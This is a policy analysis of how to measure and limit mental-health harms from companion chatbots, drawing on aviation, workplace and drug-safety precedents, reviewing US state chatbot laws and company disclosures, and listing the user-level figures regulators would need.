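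Both commissions wanted to cut the accident rate by 80% within about ten years, far more than was needed to offset growth in air traffic. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, estimated that fatal commercial accidents in the United States would rise from 6 to 9 a year by 2007 if the rate didn't change. A one-third cut in the rate would have kept the number level. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007) reported that October that fatal crashes had fallen by 65% over the decade.

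The planners expected the public to judge aviation by the number of crashes, so they did not argue that flying was already safe enough for each passenger, even though the risk of dying was only about 1 in 2 million flights. As crashes became rarer, safety teams had fewer to study, so they began to analyze data from flights that had landed safely. A chatbot company could likewise study conversations in which its model encouraged a delusion but nobody is known to have come to harm, which far outnumber deaths.

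The comparison with aviation fails in several ways. Everyone notices an airliner crash, and investigators can usually work out the cause. Risk also varies more among chatbot users than among passengers on the same plane, who share nearly the same risk. The second commission also wanted airlines to share safety data without fear of punishment, but a chatbot company facing dozens of lawsuits has good reason not to record its near misses, let alone share them with competitors.

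Aviation planners measured risk per departure because much of the danger comes during takeoff and landing, so a long flight is not much riskier than a short one. Nobody knows yet whether chatbot risk is best measured per user, per message or per hour of continuous conversation.

### Britain's two kinds of limit

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates dangerous workplaces, sets separate limits for individual and societal risk. Its 2001 guidance treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as normally intolerable for a member of the public, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

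Among a billion users, an annual risk of death of 1 in a million would mean 1,000 deaths a year. A limit on individual risk alone would therefore allow a number of deaths that most people would find shocking.

The limit on societal risk doesn't solve this, because it deals with disasters. The guidance treats an industrial site as intolerable if an accident that kills 50 or more people is likely there more than once in 5,000 years. A thousand separate deaths at home would never exceed that limit. A regulator could count all the deaths that one model contributes to as a single accident, since every user gets the same model, but cars and alcohol would also be intolerable by that standard.

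The rule about disproportionate cost is more useful for chatbots. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and prevents one death a year for every million users. A company with a million users would pay $10 million for each death it prevented, but one with a billion users would pay only $10,000. Growth therefore makes it reasonable to demand more safeguards. This argument works for fixed costs, such as the cost of developing a better test. It is weaker for safeguards that require human review or interrupt users, because the expense of review and the annoyance to users grow with the service.

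### Drugs after approval

Drug regulators expect to miss rare harms before release. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, the true risk could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. Regulators therefore keep monitoring a drug once doctors start prescribing it, and they can add warnings, restrict who receives it or stop its use.

The first American vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea, went on sale in 1998. In July 1999 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised doctors to suspend its use after 15 reports of infants with a dangerous bowel obstruction. Later studies put the risk at around 1 in 10,000, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October. The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines tested each in a trial of more than 60,000 infants.

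The agency acted on a small number of reports, before it knew how large the risk was. That caution also did harm in poor countries, where rotavirus was killing several hundred thousand children a year and the vaccine would have prevented far more deaths than it caused. Replacements did not arrive until 2006.

Chatbot harms are harder to monitor in this way. The bowel obstructions tended to occur within two weeks of a dose, and doctors had records of who had received one. Chatbot use has no single date from which to count, and doctors often don't know that a patient uses a chatbot. Companies also replace models so quickly that a model may be gone before anyone finishes studying it. However, a company can return to an earlier model within days, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

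### Promises a company could make

A company could promise that its chatbot will cause at most 1 excess case per 100,000 users a year, that it will cause at most 9,000 excess cases in total, or that the company will cut risk faster than its user base grows. The table shows how three invented services would do against these promises over a year.

| Users | Excess cases per 100,000 users | Total excess cases | Ceiling on risk per user | Ceiling on total | Cuts outpace growth |
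|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 million to 1.2 billion | 1 to 0.8 | 8,000 to 9,600 | Met | Missed | Missed |
| 800 million to 1.2 billion | 2 to 1.2 | 16,000 to 14,400 | Missed | Missed | Met |
| 1 million to 2 million | 12 to 5 | 120 to 100 | Missed | Met | Met |

**A ceiling on risk per user** would let the first service add 1,600 cases. A company could also meet the ceiling by attracting low-risk users or excluding high-risk ones. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18 in November 2025. That may well protect teenagers, but if they move to a less careful service, the company's figures could improve while total harm rises. A company that banned everyone who mentioned suicide would also improve its average but leave those people with less help. If a company makes this promise, it should use standardized rates and report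 how many people it turns away.

**A ceiling on excess cases** limits total harm, but it could stop a safe service from taking users away from a dangerous one. It also gives a company a reason not to look for cases. Suppose hospitals record 300 excess cases. If they record 15% of all such cases, the true number is 2,000, and if they record 30%, it is 1,000. The company would benefit from arguing for 30%. One remedy is to apply the ceiling to the top of the plausible range. A company with a best estimate of 2,000 and a range that extended to 12,000 would then be judged on 12,000, which would give it a reason to pay for better studies. The estimates would have to come from an independent body, and at present the range might be so wide that every large company would exceed the ceiling.

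**Cutting risk faster than growth** is the promise closest to the aviation target, and it doesn't require anyone to decide how many cases are acceptable. But it favors companies that start with a high risk. The smallest service in the table keeps this promise although its users still have more than six times the risk of the first service's users. A company could also release a flattering model, fix it and take credit for the improvement. Using the lowest risk the company has ever achieved as the baseline would make cheating harder. The promise should also forbid any increase in risk per user, because otherwise a service that lost half its users could let the risk to those who remain double.

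A threshold for withdrawing a model needs a measure that responds quickly and doesn't depend on publicity. Suppose a register normally receives reports of 10 cases a month linked to a model, and the company promises to withdraw the model if the count reaches 20 in any month. Chance alone would trigger a withdrawal in about 1 month out of 290. But if a news story prompted doctors to report three times as many cases, the count would reach 20 in almost every month, even if the model had become no more dangerous. A company could also avoid the threshold by declining to help fund the register.

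Thresholds based on the chatbot's replies would work better. A company could run the same set of long, difficult conversations before each release and check live replies in the first few days, without waiting for anyone to become ill. The tests have to be good, since OpenAI's standard tests did not catch the problem with the April 2025 update. When a threshold is crossed, the company should start with something less drastic than withdrawing the model, such as limiting long conversations or going back to the previous model. If the only option were to remove a model that millions of people liked, the company would be tempted to find fault with the test.

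None of these measures would be enough alone. The third promise, with a fixed baseline and standardized rates, seems best for judging progress over several years, while thresholds for replies are better for deciding whether to keep a model this week. But cases are so hard to count that a company would probably have to judge its progress by replies, at least until randomized rollouts or hospital studies give better estimates of harm.

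### What the law requires

California's first law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires companies to have a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, to publish the details, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The law covers chatbots that can meet "a user's social needs" and sustain a relationship, with exceptions for uses such as customer service.

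From July 1, 2027, companies must also report once a year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. Each report will give the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describe the company's protocols. The law requires companies to use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, but it limits the report to the items it lists, so the report won't include the number of users with such thoughts.

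A referral count is a poor measure of safety. Suppose two chatbots each have 100,000 users in crisis in a year. One detects 90% of them and shows each a helpline number once, making 90,000 referrals. The other detects only 30% but shows each of them the number ten times, making 300,000. The second chatbot would have more than three times as many referrals, although it missed most of the users in crisis. Since the report doesn't have to include the number of users, readers can't calculate a rate.

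An earlier draft of the California bill would have required more informative reports. According to an analysis for the state legislature, companies would have had to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up the subject. The draft also required regular independent audits.

On September 10, 2026, California enacted Adam's Law, a child-protection law named after Adam Raine and supported by OpenAI, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), combines changes to the product with help for individual children. Starting in July 2027, companies that allow children to use a companion chatbot must limit them by default to one hour per session and two hours a day, and take reasonable measures to prevent excessive flattery.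 If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a linked parent, unless that would endanger the child, or give the child a direct connection to a helpline.

Companies must also assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot. If a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years. Independent audits begin by 2029, although companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit.

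This bill also lost some of its provisions on data before it passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) describes a June draft that would have required companies to consider data from actual use when assessing risks, allowed researchers to apply for anonymized audit data, and required the attorney general to publish a yearly report. The final law requires a summary of test results but includes none of these three provisions.

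Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Crisis protocols are common, but the laws cover different products and impose different duties. In late October, New York added restrictions on how chatbots may behave with children (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

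Oregon and Washington require companies to publish their yearly figures on their websites instead of sending them to a state agency, according to the law firm Miller Nash. Oregon also requires companies to explain how clinical best practices guide the chatbot when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. How the chatbot responds then matters more than the number of referrals, but the explanation won't show how often the chatbot follows the policy it describes.

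Which chatbots these laws cover may matter as much as what they require. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies are trying to write state rules that exempt some of their key products. If general assistants were exempt, the official figures would leave out the services with the most users.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they measure and monitor harm to children from companion chatbots. The companies included OpenAI, Character.AI and Google's parent, Alphabet. The orders did not require them to publish anything.

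### What the companies publish

OpenAI has published more about its users than the law requires, including estimates in an October 2025 post of how many show signs of a crisis. In that post, OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. Those tests are useful for comparing models, but they don't update the October estimates.

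Anthropic reported in June 2025 that 2.9% of Claude conversations involved emotional support, advice or companionship. Its later study of distorted beliefs gave rates per conversation but not per user.

Google publishes safety test results for its Gemini models, and Character.AI describes its safeguards and age restrictions, but neither appears to have published the share of its users in crisis. OpenAI gets most of the headlines about users in crisis partly because it published a figure. If other companies conclude that it is safer not to publish, voluntary disclosure will probably not last, which is a good reason to require the same figures from every company.

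### The figures outsiders still need

| Figure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Different people who use the chatbot in a year, by age group and country | The denominator for a yearly risk, and whether newcomers have changed the average |
| People who have very long conversations, and how often | Whether the heaviest use is growing faster than the user base |
| Different people whom detectors flag in a year, and how many for the first time | How much of the weekly prevalence comes from the same people |
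| Sensitivity and specificity of the detectors | How many flagged users are really in crisis, and how many others the detectors miss |
| The rate of dangerous replies, as well as the percentage cut | How many dangerous replies remain |
| Alerts to parents and other contacts, with the share that were false alarms | Whether alerts reach the right families |
| Deaths and hospital admissions the company knows about, and how it learned of them | A minimum count of serious cases linked to the chatbot |

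Companies could produce most of these figures from data they already hold, but measuring the detectors' accuracy would require clinicians to check samples of conversations. To protect privacy, companies could publish group totals and leave out any group with only a few people.

The figures would also have to remain comparable when a company improved its detectors. Statistical agencies face the same problem when they change how they measure prices or unemployment, and they often run the old and new methods side by side for a while. If a company ran both detectors on the same users in the same week, any difference would come from the detectors, so the company could adjust its earlier figures and continue the series.

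Deaths and hospital admissions would be the hardest for a company to report, because it may learn of them only from a relative, a journalist or a lawsuit. A company that made it easy for families to report a death would probably record more deaths than one that ignored their emails. Regulators should therefore treat a low count as reassuring only if the company can show that it looked for cases.
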